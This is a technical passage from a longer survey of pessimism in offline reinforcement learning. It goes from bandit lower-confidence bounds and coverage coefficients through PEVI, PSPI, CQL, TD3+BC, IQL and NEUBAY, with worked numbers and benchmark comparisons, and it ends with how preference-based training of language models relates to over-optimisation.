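The greedy rule picks Arm 1 because of its four successes, while the pessimistic rule picks Arm 2. An arm that succeeds half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of succeeding four times in a row.

The proof that this works takes two lines. Let R(a) be an arm's true average reward, L(a) its lower bound, a* the best arm and â the arm with the highest lower bound. If all the intervals are correct, then

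R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − L(â)
≤ R(a*) − L(a*).

The first line holds because L(â) is no higher than R(â), and the second because â has the highest lower bound. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which L underestimates the best arm. That amount is at most twice the best arm's half-width, however uncertain the other arms are.

If Arm 3 is the best, the theorem limits the loss to 0.29. (The intervals give a tighter limit of 0.09, since Arm 3 is worth at most 0.84 and Arm 2 at least 0.75.) If Arm 1 is the best, the theorem's limit is 0.72, because four trials leave its value so uncertain. The proof also works with any other arm in place of a*, so the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any arm that has plenty of data.

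### Coverage of one policy or of all

A coefficient C can measure coverage. For each pair of state and action, we compare how often a policy would meet the pair with how often the pair occurs in the data, and C is the largest ratio of the first to the second. For a policy that always picks the same arm, C is 1 divided by the arm's share of the trials. C is about 1.1 for Arm 2, 11 for Arm 3 and 276 for Arm 1.

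The error bounds in this field grow with √C. The usual bound for a greedy method uses the largest C of any policy, here 276, so the data must cover every policy the learner might choose (all-policy coverage). The bound for a pessimistic method uses the C of whichever policy one wants to match, so the data need to cover only that policy (single-policy coverage).

In sequential problems, all-policy coverage may be impossible. Jiang and Xie give the example of a tree in which every sequence of actions leads to a different state. With two actions and 20 steps, some policy has a C of over a million, whatever the data set. But if the data come from one good policy, that policy has a C of 1.

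A learner could in theory penalise each policy according to its C, but in such problems C can't be determined from the data. Jin and colleagues and later researchers found algorithms that don't use C. Because C appears only in the algorithms' guarantees, a user can compute a lower bound on the learned policy's return but usually can't compute how far that policy falls short of the best one.

### Pessimistic value iteration

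The algorithm of Jin and colleagues, pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), works backwards from the last of H steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. It sets the value V to zero after the last step. Then, at each step h, it does the following:

1. For every state s and action a, estimate the reward plus the average of V_{h+1} over the possible next states. Call this estimate E_h(s, a).
2. Calculate an error bar Γ_h(s, a), which is larger where there is less data.
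3. Set Q_h(s, a) = E_h(s, a) − Γ_h(s, a), but no lower than zero and no higher than the number of steps left.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest Q_h, and let V_h(s) be that highest value.

The main premise is that, with a stated probability, the error in E_h(s, a) is at most Γ_h(s, a) for all states, actions and steps at once. If so, V never overestimates what the learned policy will earn. The proof is by induction, starting after the last step, where V is correctly zero. Suppose V_{h+1} is nowhere too high. E_h can exceed the true average of reward plus V_{h+1} by at most Γ_h, and the algorithm subtracts Γ_h, so Q_h is not too high either. Neither is V_h, because it is one of these Q_h values.

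The loss is bounded in a similar way. At each step on the best policy's path, E_h may be too low by Γ_h, and the algorithm then subtracts another Γ_h. The total loss compared with the best policy is therefore at most

2 × (the sum over all steps of the average Γ_h on the best policy's path).

If that path has ten steps and the error bar at each step is 0.05, the learned policy loses at most 1 out of a possible 10, however large the error bars are elsewhere.

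Jin and colleagues give a formula for valid error bars in linear Markov decision processes, where the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of d known features. If φ is the vector of features for a state and action, the error bar is β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), where Λ is the identity matrix plus the sum of φφᵀ over the records for that step. When there are few enough states and actions to list in a table, the error bar is β/√(N + 1), where N is the number of records of that state and action at that step.

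The multiplier β is proportional to dH, up to a logarithmic factor. In a tabular problem with 100 state-action pairs and 100 steps, β is about 10,000, ignoring the constant and the logarithm. The bound on the loss is then vacuous unless the pairs on the best path have about 400 million records each. Jin and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can guarantee a loss smaller than a constant times the same sum without β, so PEVI is optimal only up to a factor of about β.

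*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) gives a much sharper result for tables, using error bars that depend on how much the value of the next state varies. To come within ε of the best policy, the learner needs about SC/((1 − γ)³ε²) records, ignoring a constant and a logarithm, where S is the number of states, γ the discount factor and C the best policy's coefficient. On the hardest problems, no method can succeed with substantially fewer. With 1,000 states, ten actions, γ = 0.9, C = 2 and an allowed loss of ε = 1 out of 10, the formula gives two million records. The table of transition probabilities has ten million entries, so pessimism can find a good policy from far less data than it would take to estimate the whole model.

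### Keeping every value function that fits the data

Valid error bars for every state and action are hard to obtain outside tabular and linear problems. They can also cause too much pessimism, because they let every estimate take its lowest value at the same time. *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) instead calculates a lower bound only for a policy's return from the starting state.

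Their method begins with a class F of candidate value functions, such as all linear functions of some features. A function's Bellman error under a policy is the difference between its value for a state and action and the reward plus its discounted average value at the next step. The policy's true value function has no Bellman error anywhere. The version space of a policy is the set of functions in F whose average squared Bellman error on the data is below a threshold, and the learner solves

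max over policies π of ( min over f in π's version space of the return that f predicts for π ).

When outcomes are random, the average squared error overstates the Bellman error. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10. The action's correct value is 5, but every recorded outcome differs from it by 5, so the average squared error is 25. Xie and colleagues therefore fit a second function to the same outcomes and subtract its squared error. In this example, the best fit also has an error of 25, so the difference is zero, which is the correct Bellman error.

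The proof builds on the two lines for the bandit:

1. The threshold is high enough to keep the true value function in the version space. The minimum over that space is then at most the policy's true return.
2. By the bandit argument, the loss relative to any policy π is at most the gap between π's return and its lower bound.
3. That gap is at most the average size of the Bellman error over the states and actions that π visits, divided by 1 − γ.
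4. The data limit the squared Bellman error only on the recorded states and actions. On those that π visits, it can be up to C times as large, where C is π's coefficient.

With n records, the loss is at most of order

(V_max / (1 − γ)) × √( C log(|F||Π|/δ) / n ).

V_max is the highest possible return, |F| and |Π| are the numbers of value functions and policies, and δ is the allowed probability of failure.

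This bound can also be vacuous. Xie and colleagues set the threshold at 139V_max² log(|F||Π|/δ)/n when F contains the true value functions. If the logarithm is 100, γ is 0.99 and C is 1, the best possible value, steps 3 and 4 give a limit below V_max only with more than 139 million records. This is true even if the true squared Bellman errors are no larger than the threshold. But the method improves on PEVI in linear problems with few actions, where its bound requires fewer records by a factor of about d.

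### An algorithm that can run

No computer can search all policies in a large problem. Xie and colleagues therefore also propose pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), which builds up its policy in rounds:

1. Start with a policy π₁ that chooses actions at random.
2. In round t, find the function f_t in F that minimises the predicted return of π_t plus λ times its estimated squared Bellman error, where λ is a fixed weight.
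3. Multiply the probability of each action in π_t by exp(ηf_t(s, a)), where η is a step size, and rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. This gives π_{t+1}.
4. After T rounds, return a mixture of all T policies. At the start of each episode, the mixture draws one of them at random and follows it to the end.

The mixture is necessary because the proof bounds only the average loss over the T rounds, and the last policy could be worse than the average.

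Step 2 is a minimax problem because the estimate of the Bellman error itself contains an optimisation. The proof assumes an oracle, a subroutine that always solves this problem. Such an oracle exists for linear functions, where the problem reduces to minimising a convex quadratic, but no known method is guaranteed to find the solution for neural networks.

However, the bound on the loss falls more slowly for PSPI than for the full search. With n records, it falls like n^(−1/2) for the full search but like n^(−1/5) for PSPI, or n^(−1/3) for PSPI with linear functions. Halving the bound therefore takes four times as much data for the full search, 32 times for PSPI in general and eight times for linear PSPI. The best number of rounds for PSPI grows like n^(2/5), which is about 250 for a million records, and the learner has to store the value function from every round.

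### What each proof needs

All these proofs assume that the records come from the environment where the policy will act, but their other assumptions differ. PEVI's proof allows whoever collected the data to have chosen actions in any way, while Xie and colleagues assume that the records are independent.

| | PEVI | Version-space search | PSPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error bars | Valid for every state, action and step at once | None | None |
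| Class of value functions | Contains the one-step update of any function | Contains every policy's value function, and is Bellman complete for the policy to match | Is Bellman complete for every policy the algorithm might produce |
| Computation | One regression per step | A search over all policies | A minimax oracle |
| Result | A separate rule for each step | One policy | A mixture of all past policies |

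A class of functions is Bellman complete for a policy if it contains the one-step update of each of its members, which is the reward plus the discounted average value at the next step. Adding a function to the class can break this premise, because the class must then contain the new function's update, the update of that update, and so on. Jiang and Xie point out that a richer class can violate the premise more than a smaller one, so a larger neural network doesn't necessarily bring the method closer to its guarantee. This differs from ordinary prediction, where a richer class can at least represent everything the smaller one could.

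It would be much easier if the class only had to contain the true value function, but a standard fitting method can then diverge, even with unlimited data and a class with a single adjustable number. Jiang and Xie credit Foster and colleagues with proving in 2021 that no method can estimate a policy's return efficiently given only good coverage and a class containing the true value function.

PEVI's assumption about the function class is even stronger. When the class consists of linear functions of some features, the assumption holds only if the environment is a linear Markov decision process with those features.

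### The link to robust Markov decision processes

Instead of value functions, the learner can keep every model that fits the data almost as well as the best one, then pick the policy with the highest worst-case return over that set. This is the robust Markov decision process described at the start, with these models as the uncertainty set U. Jiang and Xie explain that researchers on robust decision processes usually take U as given and study how to compute the policy. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must also build U from data, and the guarantees show how the loss depends on coverage.

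PEVI resembles the standard algorithm for rectangular sets. It uses separate error bars, so it also assumes a separate worst case for each state. This can add pessimism for the same reason that making a set rectangular can.

When Jiang and Xie apply PSPI's proof to robust decision processes, however, it works only if the models in U differ in their rewards alone. The proof averages over the rounds along a single path, the path of the policy to match, but that path can differ from round to round if the opponent can also change the transition probabilities.

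Worst-case return is also not the only possible objective. A policy's regret under a model is how far it falls short of the best policy for that model. In ordinary learning, maximising return and minimising regret are the same thing, but they can differ once the learner considers the worst case. In the earlier example with two actions and three models, Action A always pays 5, while Action B pays 10, 9 or 2:

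| | Regret, Model 1 | Regret, Model 2 | Regret, Model 3 | Worst regret | Worst return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action A | 5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Action B | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

A has the better worst-case return, and B has the better worst-case regret. Choosing B with probability 5/8 and A otherwise lowers the worst-case regret to about 1.9, but the worst-case return is then about 3.1, well below what A guarantees.

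A firm that already has a working policy may prefer a third objective, the worst-case improvement over that policy. Keeping the existing policy gives zero improvement under every model, so the policy chosen by this objective can't be worse than the existing one if U contains the true model. Maximising the worst-case return doesn't guarantee this. If the firm's policy is B and Model 1 is true, switching to A for its better worst case lowers the firm's return by 5. With enough data, the possible loss shrinks, because a policy that collected the data has a C of 1, and Xie and colleagues' bound limits how far their learned policy can fall below it.

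### When imitation does better

Copying the most common action in the data is a simpler rule than pessimism, and with expert data it can work better. Rashidinejad and colleagues compared the two for bandits. With N records, the loss from pessimism is at most of order √(C/N), up to a logarithmic factor, where C is 1 divided by the best arm's share of the data. If C is 2 or more, no rule has a better worst-case guarantee, except perhaps by that logarithmic factor.

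If C is below 2, the best arm makes up more than half of the data on average, and the chance that it is not the most common arm falls exponentially with N. For example, if its share is 80% and there are 100 records, the loss from imitation is at most about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, while √(C/N) is 0.11. But if the best arm makes up 40% of the data and a bad arm 60%, imitation almost always picks the bad arm when there are enough records.

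In the three-armed example, both rules pick Arm 2. If Arm 2's average were 0.5 instead of 0.8, its lower bound would be 0.45, and pessimism would pick Arm 3. Imitation would still pick Arm 2, since it ignores the rewards.

Pessimism turns into imitation if the error bars are wide enough, because the arm with the most trials then has the highest lower bound. With no error bars, it becomes the greedy rule. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that no single setting of the confidence level gives the best rate both for C below 2 and for larger C, so the user would have to know roughly how good the data are to choose the best setting.

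This problem disappears when the learner chooses an arm in each of two or more situations, such as for different types of patient. The loss from pessimism is then of order √(S(C − 1)/N) + S/N, where S is the number of situations, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. When C is 1, the loss is of order S/N, the same as for imitation. The user doesn't need to know C. For sequential problems, Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that pessimism has the best rate, apart from factors that depend on the horizon, when the data come almost entirely from an expert or when C is at least about 1.1. They conjectured that this also holds between these two cases.

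## What deep offline reinforcement learning kept of pessimism

Deep offline reinforcement learning uses neural networks to represent values and policies, and none of its common methods satisfies the assumptions in the proofs for PEVI and PSPI. Most still discourage actions that the data don't support, but they use penalties and constraints that are much easier to compute than a valid lower bound.

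These methods try to stop the greedy rule's mistake from building up over many steps. The learner fits a function Q(s, a), often called a critic, which predicts the return from taking action a in state s and then following the learner's policy. Training moves Q(s, a) towards the recorded reward plus the discounted Q value of the action the policy would choose in the next state. If that action is rare in the data, its Q value is largely a guess. The policy favours the actions with the highest guesses, and training passes the errors back to earlier states.

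### Where the proven algorithms break

Jiang and Xie explain that PSPI's minimax problem is difficult to tune with neural networks, so a practical version from 2022 uses ordinary step-by-step updates. In tasks with a fixed number of steps, these updates fit the values of the last steps first and then freeze them, so pessimism about the starting state can hardly influence the later values, which breaks the guarantee.

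PEVI adapts more easily, because a network can replace the linear regression, but it still needs valid error bars. The last-layer heuristic uses the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as the features in PEVI's linear formula. But the proof assumes that the designer fixed the features in advance and that the environment is linear in them. A network learns its features from the data, and it may give an unfamiliar state almost the same features as a familiar one. The error bar is then small even though the prediction is unreliable.

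Both proofs also rely on choosing the best actions separately in each state. A single policy network has to trade off performance in some states against performance in others, and it can only do so over the recorded states, which may differ from those a good policy would visit. Jiang and Xie list this as an open problem.

### Conservative Q-learning

The best-known substitute is conservative Q-learning (CQL), from Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. CQL adds a penalty to the usual training objective and minimises

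α × average of [ log Σ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded a) ] + ½ × average squared Bellman error.

The sum covers all actions in a recorded state, and its logarithm is close to the highest Q value there. Suppose a state has one recorded action with a Q value of 2 and one unrecorded action with a Q value of 6. The bracket is about 4.02. If training lowers the unrecorded action's value to 1, the bracket falls to 0.31. The data contain no record of that action that could raise its value again.

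The theory is simplest for a closely related penalty, which replaces the logarithm with the policy's own average Q value. Let π(a) be the policy's probability of an action, b(a) the action's share of the data in that state and T(a) the value that ordinary training would aim for. If the values are in a table, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

Q(a) = T(a) − α( π(a)/b(a) − 1 ).

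CQL thus lowers the value of any action that the policy chooses more often than the data do, and raises the others. Suppose one action makes up 90% of the data and another 10%, and the policy reverses these proportions. The value of the action that is rarer in the data falls by 8α, and the value of the other rises by about 0.9α. The policy's average value falls by about 7.1α. A single action's value can therefore be too high while the policy's average value is still a lower bound, which makes CQL less pessimistic than a method that lowers every value.

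Kumar and colleagues prove that this average is a lower bound on the policy's true value if α is large enough to outweigh the sampling error. The necessary α depends on constants of the environment that the user doesn't know. If the policy matches the data exactly, the penalty is zero and no α is large enough. The main theorems assume that the learner can represent every value exactly, although the paper extends them to linear functions and to a theory of very wide networks. The theorem for the version that learns values and policy together requires the policy to change slowly.

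In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues gave the policy a low learning rate for this last reason. But they set α to a constant or adjusted it automatically, instead of computing it from the theorem. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial and review, notes that the penalty acts like a conservative estimate without explicitly estimating uncertainty. For a fixed α, an action that makes up 10% of the data in some state gets the same penalty whether the data contain ten records of it or 10,000. PEVI's error bar would be much smaller with 10,000 records.

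Kumar and colleagues also bound how much worse the learned policy can perform than the policy that collected the data, but this bound can easily be vacuous. With four actions, a discount factor of 0.99, rewards between −1 and 1, 10,000 records in every state, and the formula's constants set to 1, sampling error alone adds at least 400 to the bound. The formula subtracts the policy's improvement on the recorded data, which is at most 200 because returns lie between −100 and 100. The bound is therefore at least 200, which is already the largest loss possible.

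The measured results were much better than this. In three tasks where Kumar and colleagues compared predicted with actual returns, CQL's predictions were too low, as intended. With 1% of a large Atari data set, CQL scored 14,012 at Q*bert, while the best earlier method scored 384. With 10%, it still led in three of five games but lost to an older method at Seaquest and Asterix.

CQL did especially well on data from a mix of good and bad policies. On a data set that combined records of a random policy and an expert policy for a simulated walking robot, it scored 91 on a scale where an expert gets about 100, and no earlier method scored above 3. But *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) varied the share of random data in two such tasks and found that CQL's performance fell as that share rose. This fits the formula, since the penalty pulls the policy towards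 actions that are common in the data, whether they are good or bad.

### Staying near the recorded actions

A simpler approach leaves the values alone and restricts the policy. Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, started from TD3, an online method that trains two critics and uses the smaller prediction. They added a behaviour-cloning term, which penalises the squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one. The resulting method, TD3+BC, chooses the policy that maximises the average of

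λQ(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)²,

where λ is 2.5 divided by the average size of the Q values. Apart from rescaling the states, this is the only change to TD3.

Suppose the recorded action is 0, actions can range from −1 to 1, and the critic predicts a return of 100 + 10a. Maximizing that prediction alone would give an action of 1. With the extra term, λ is 0.025 and the best action is 0.125. But if the critic wrongly predicts 100 + 100a, the best action is 1 again. The term discourages departures from the data but doesn't limit them. It also doesn't account for how many records support the critic's prediction, and TD3+BC gives no lower bound on the policy's value.

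Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Ilya Kostrikov, Ashvin Nair and Sergey Levine introduced, avoids using the values of unrecorded actions at all. It works like this:

1. In each state, fit a value V to the Q values of the recorded actions, giving more weight to the cases where Q is above V.
2. Move Q(s, a) towards the recorded reward plus the discounted V of the next state.
3. Train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, with a weight that grows exponentially with Q − V.

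Suppose the data for a state contain two actions equally often, with Q values of 0 and 10. Ordinary averaging gives V = 5. Giving Q values above V a weight of 0.9 and those below it a weight of 0.1 gives V = 9. As the weight on Q values above V approaches 1, V approaches the value of the best recorded action.

IQL has no separate correction for small samples. In the earlier three-armed example, Arm 1 had succeeded in all four trials and Arm 2 had averaged 0.8 over 1,000. If the imitation weight is exp(3(Q − V)), the policy picks Arm 2 about 92% of the time and Arm 1 less than 1%. This caution comes from how often each arm appears in the data. If the 3 is replaced with a large enough number, the policy almost always picks Arm 1, as the greedy rule does.

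### Taking the minimum of several critics

Another substitute is to train several critics from different starting points and use their lowest prediction. The critics should differ more where the data are thin, so the minimum resembles a lower confidence bound.

The minimum of several critics' estimates is a valid lower bound only if at least one estimate is no higher than the true value, and critics trained on the same data can share an error. Suppose ten critics share an error of +5, and each also has an independent normal error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Their minimum is then still about 3.5 too high on average. Kumar and colleagues found that the minimum over an ensemble tended to overestimate returns in their three tasks, across various ensemble sizes.

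A later method, EDAC, also trains the critics to differ from each other. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 76.0 for EDAC and 61.6 for CQL on 12 robot data sets. CQL, which has a lower-bound theorem, therefore does worse here than EDAC, which relies on disagreement between networks.

| Substitute | How it imitates pessimism | What the proof is missing |
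|---|---|---|
| Practical PSPI | Learns low values for the current policy | An exact solution of the minimax problem |
| Last-layer error bars | Subtracts PEVI's linear penalty | Fixed features in which the environment is linear |
| CQL | Lowers values of actions the policy overuses | A large enough α, and exactly represented values |
| TD3+BC | Penalises distance from recorded actions | Any lower bound on value |
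| IQL | Learns values from recorded actions only | An allowance for small samples |
| Minimum over critics | Uses the lowest prediction | A guarantee that one critic is low enough |

### A one-line change against elaborate methods

Fujimoto and Gu tested TD3+BC on D4RL, a collection of recorded data for simulated tasks. They used 15 data sets from three robots, with behaviour ranging from random to expert, and trained each method five times. In the table, expert performance on every data set would score roughly 1,500.

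| Method | Total score | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 595 | not reported |
| CQL | 764 | 4 h 11 min |
| Fisher-BRC | 975 | 2 h 12 min |
| TD3+BC | 979 | 39 min |

Fisher-BRC, one of the best methods of the time, includes a separate network that models the recorded actions. TD3+BC matched its performance with almost no extra computation. CQL's score depends on who ran it. On data that mixed medium and expert behaviour for one robot, Kumar and colleagues reported a score of 62, but Fujimoto and Gu got 27 from the published code.

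The elaborate methods also depended on details outside their theory. When Fujimoto and Gu removed such details, including CQL's modified network architecture and initial imitation phase, performance dropped sharply on many data sets. Similar details had a comparable effect on PPO's performance in online learning. A user with only a fixed data set would find it much harder to discover which details a new task needs.

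These results are from 2021, and better methods have since appeared. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents TD3+BC as a simple and strong baseline.

### Good behaviour from wrong rewards

A method can score well on a benchmark without having learned good values. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that pessimistic methods can learn the right behaviour from wrong rewards, such as rewards of zero everywhere or the true rewards with their signs reversed. The experiments used D4RL's robots and a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

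The explanation combines pessimism with a bias in the data. A pessimistic learner assigns a very low return to leaving the states and actions in the data, so it favours behaviour that can stay within them for a long time. In a hopping task, an episode ends when the robot falls. If the longest recorded episodes come from robots that hop well, staying within the data for a long time means hopping well, even when the rewards are useless.

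This benefit of pessimism protects users who specify the reward badly. But it depends on data in which long episodes correlate with good behaviour, and another data set may have the opposite bias. The same effect also makes benchmark results harder to interpret, since a method can do well on such data without learning anything from the rewards.

### Setting the amount of pessimism

All these methods have settings that determine how far the policy may depart from the data. Benchmark studies routinely choose them by training several policies, trying each one in the real environment and keeping the best, although offline learning is meant for cases where nobody can do this safely or cheaply. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings per data set by performance in the real environment, following what they describe as common practice. Fujimoto and Gu found no mention of separate data for tuning in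 the CQL or Fisher-BRC papers.

Jiang and Xie point out that the standard estimators can't generally choose between two candidate value functions from the data alone, even when one of them is exactly right. The natural test, comparing their squared Bellman errors on the data, can pick the wrong one.

In the earlier example, an action led with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, and the correct function had an average squared error of 25 on records of that step. A wrong function that assigns 5 to the action and both states has no error on those records. On records of the second step, when the learner collects the 0 or the 10 and the episode ends, the correct function has no error and the wrong one has an average squared error of 25. If 60% of the records come from the first step, the average over all records is 15 for the correct function and 10 for the wrong one.

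The correction in version-space pessimism requires a class of functions that contains the one-step update of each candidate. The two candidates happen to form such a class here, but two trained networks generally do not. A user could instead estimate each policy's return with a separate learning method, but would then have to choose that method's settings.

Jiang and Xie describe a partial solution. It rounds both candidates' predictions and groups all state-action pairs that get the same two rounded values. If one candidate is correct, a function that is constant within each group can closely approximate the true values, and such functions don't need Bellman completeness. However, the method requires a stronger coverage assumption about the grouped version of the environment.

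The form of the records can also matter. *A Tutorial* (Che, 2025) lists which combinations of assumptions make offline learning possible with a reasonable amount of data. When the features can represent every policy's values and the data cover every policy, learning is feasible from complete episodes of a real policy but can be infeasible from separate steps drawn from an arbitrary distribution. Even complete episodes are not enough when the class of candidate value functions contains only one policy's values and the data cover only that policy.

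### What happens with much more data

More data should reduce the need for pessimism, and some conservative methods have improved with scale. In 2022, Aviral Kumar and other researchers trained a version of CQL with up to 80 million parameters on recorded play from 40 Atari games. *Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales and Generalizes* reports that a single policy reached near-human performance and that larger networks did better. The policy also outperformed the recorded play when that play was mediocre. The researchers used a different network architecture and loss function, so the result supports the CQL penalty only as part of a well-engineered system.

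Q-Transformer, a 2023 method from Google's robotics researchers, applied a similar idea to real robots. It trains a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on human demonstrations and robots' own attempts. Its penalty pushes the values of unrecorded actions towards the lowest possible return. In the researchers' tests on many manipulation tasks, it did better than imitation and earlier offline methods. Neither system computed a valid lower bound on its policy's return.

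*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) tested offline methods on difficult tasks with up to 1,000 times as much data as usual, and many of the methods stopped improving well below the maximum score. The researchers suspected that long horizons were the main cause, and their further experiments supported this.

One way to shorten the horizon is to update values over several steps at a time. If a task has 1,000 steps and each update spans 50, information about the final reward passes through only 20 updates. Such techniques greatly improved performance on large data sets, and SHARSA, a simple new method based on them, scaled best. This suggests that the obstacle was not simply the amount of pessimism.

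*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shortening the horizon can make the best policy impossible to identify, and describes three ways this happens. It leaves open which tasks and data sets are safe. The large-data results are therefore evidence about the tasks tested and don't provide a general guarantee to replace pessimism.

### Averaging over models instead of fearing the worst

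Ni and colleagues question whether offline learning needs explicit pessimism. Their method, NEUBAY (from "neutral Bayesian"), maximises the average return over models that could explain the data. This resembles the approach of the chooser in the opening example who weighted all models equally. But NEUBAY's policy also bases its actions on what has happened so far in an episode, so it can adapt to whichever model fits.

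They illustrate the idea with two arms and 100 choices. Arm 0 gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the data contain no trials of Arm 1. A method with a large enough uncertainty penalty always picks Arm 0. The Bayesian policy briefly tries Arm 1 and then settles on whichever arm seems better. In their simulations, the Bayesian policy did slightly worse than the penalised one when Arm 1 was the worse arm, and much better when Arm 1 was the better arm.

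To see the size of this trade-off, suppose the learner tries Arm 1 ten times and then keeps the better arm. If Arm 1 gives a reward 90% of the time, the learner earns about 90, compared with 50 from always choosing Arm 0. If Arm 1 gives a reward only 10% of the time, the learner earns about 46. The learner thus gives up at most a few units for a chance to gain 40. This calculation assumes that a bad trial is no worse than a missed reward, which would not be true of a dangerous medical treatment.

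For larger tasks, NEUBAY trains 100 networks to predict rewards and next states. It then generates imaginary episodes like this:

1. Start from a recorded history and pick one of the 100 networks.
2. Let the policy act in that network's imaginary world.
3. Stop when the episode ends or when the networks disagree more than they do anywhere in the data.
4. Train the policy and critic on a mixture of real and imaginary experience.

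Earlier model-based methods usually planned only a few steps ahead because prediction errors accumulate. NEUBAY typically plans for 64 to 512 steps. Long plans reduce overestimation because they rely less on the critic. With a discount factor of 0.99, the critic's prediction at the end of a plan has a weight of 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64, and 0.006 after 512.

The stopping rule is still a form of caution, since it keeps the policy from training on predictions far outside the data. But when Ni and colleagues made it stricter, by lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of disagreement on the recorded steps, the average score on 12 D4RL robot data sets dropped from 80.1 to 22.5. The shorter plans relied more on the critic, which then severely overestimated returns.

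They tested NEUBAY on 33 data sets in four groups. It achieved the best known average score on seven of them, and three of these improvements were statistically significant. On average, however, the best conservative method was ahead in every group. (For Adroit and AntMaze, the comparison is with the best conservative method that also learns a model.)

| Group | Data sets | NEUBAY | Best conservative method |
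|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL robots | 12 | 80.1 | 83.6 |
| NeoRL robots | 9 | 64.7 | 73.3 |
| Adroit robotic hand | 6 | 21.1 | 28.1 |
| AntMaze navigation | 6 | 28.8 | 64.9 |

NEUBAY's results show that a method without an uncertainty penalty can compete, at least when its designers can tune it in the true environment, but they do not show that such methods are generally better.

### Which values the penalty changes

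The amount of pessimism may also be the wrong thing to tune, because the choice of action depends on how the values rank. A penalty of 10 on every action in a state makes the values very inaccurate but leaves their order unchanged. If two actions are worth 1.0 and 0.8, a penalty of only 0.3 on the first reverses the choice.

In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) studied how this affects a policy in situations outside its training data. Their example is a two-jointed arm that reaches for the centre of a circle. Training places the arm's shoulder at four points on the circle, 90 degrees apart, and testing uses other points. Rotating the scene doesn't change which joint movements are best, so a good policy should choose the same movements however the scene is rotated.

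They prove that very wide networks can generalise perfectly to new rotations, however large the penalty for pessimism, if the penalty is the same in all rotated versions of a state and the values of good and bad actions stay far enough apart. In some other problems, a much milder penalty that breaks the symmetry always gives a suboptimal policy.

Weltevrede and colleagues then trained ordinary networks on artificial values with different amounts of pessimism, 50 times for each setting. The table shows the average test return, where 1 is about the best possible.

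| Largest penalty | Symmetric pessimism | Asymmetric pessimism |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.23 |

With the largest asymmetric penalty, the return on the training positions also fell, to 0.51, so poor generalisation explains only part of that result. The other rows are easier to interpret because training performance was almost perfect.

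Real data sets rarely cover all rotations equally, so the resulting pessimism is usually uneven. Weltevrede and colleagues therefore trained IQL on data from one shoulder position and added a term that penalised different outputs for rotated versions of the same scene. This raised the test return from 0.49 to 0.98 with expert data and from 0.32 to 0.85 with poor data. The designer must know the symmetry in advance, and the experiments used only this one simple task.

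### Where conservatism still wins

Ni and colleagues' results suggest that the value of conservatism depends mainly on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on five of 11 data sets with poor behaviour, and on five of seven with better behaviour and moderately broad coverage. It was among the best on only three of 15 data sets with fairly good behaviour but narrow coverage, where the data show little besides one reasonable way of acting and staying close to it is hard to improve on.

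Adding an uncertainty penalty to NEUBAY is a more direct test, because everything else stays the same. A penalty raised the score from 54 to 106 on medium-quality data for the hopping robot, and from 21 to 36 on human demonstrations of a robotic hand turning a pen. But the best penalty strength differed between tasks, and in AntMaze, which also has narrow coverage, every penalty made the results worse. Averaged over the 12 D4RL robot data sets, a mild penalty made almost no difference and the strongest one reduced the score from 80.1 to 57.4.

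Ni and colleagues recommend NEUBAY when the policy can adapt after deployment, and suggest restoring uncertainty penalties where safety is critical. Such a penalty may make dangerous actions less likely, but it doesn't restore the guarantee. Fujimoto and Gu found that the performance of policies from all the offline methods they tested, including conservative ones, varied widely from one episode to the next. A policy with a good average return could still do very badly in a single episode, and its performance could depend on exactly when training stopped.

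## How preference training can be made provably pessimistic

Developers who train language models on human preferences face much the same problem as an offline learner. They usually have a fixed set of comparisons in which people or other models judged which of two responses to a prompt was better. Past some point, further training raises the estimated quality of the model's responses but lowers their true quality, which researchers call over-optimisation. Since 2023, several groups have adapted pessimism to this setting and proved that it limits over-optimisation.

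### From comparisons to a policy

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) typically has three stages:

1. Developers fine-tune a pretrained model on example responses. The result is the reference policy, π_ref.
2. People compare responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns to predict their choices.
3. An algorithm such as PPO trains the policy to earn a high predicted reward, with a KL penalty for moving away from π_ref.

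The theory treats a whole response as one action, so this is a bandit problem with a separate situation for each prompt.

The reward model usually relies on the Bradley–Terry formula from 1952. If r(x, a) is the reward of response a to prompt x, then

P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, b) − r(x, a))).

A response wins 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 99.3% of the time if its reward is higher by 5. Only the differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward for a prompt changes no prediction. Developers normally use the maximum-likelihood reward model, the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. Training a policy on it as if it were exact is another case of certainty equivalence.

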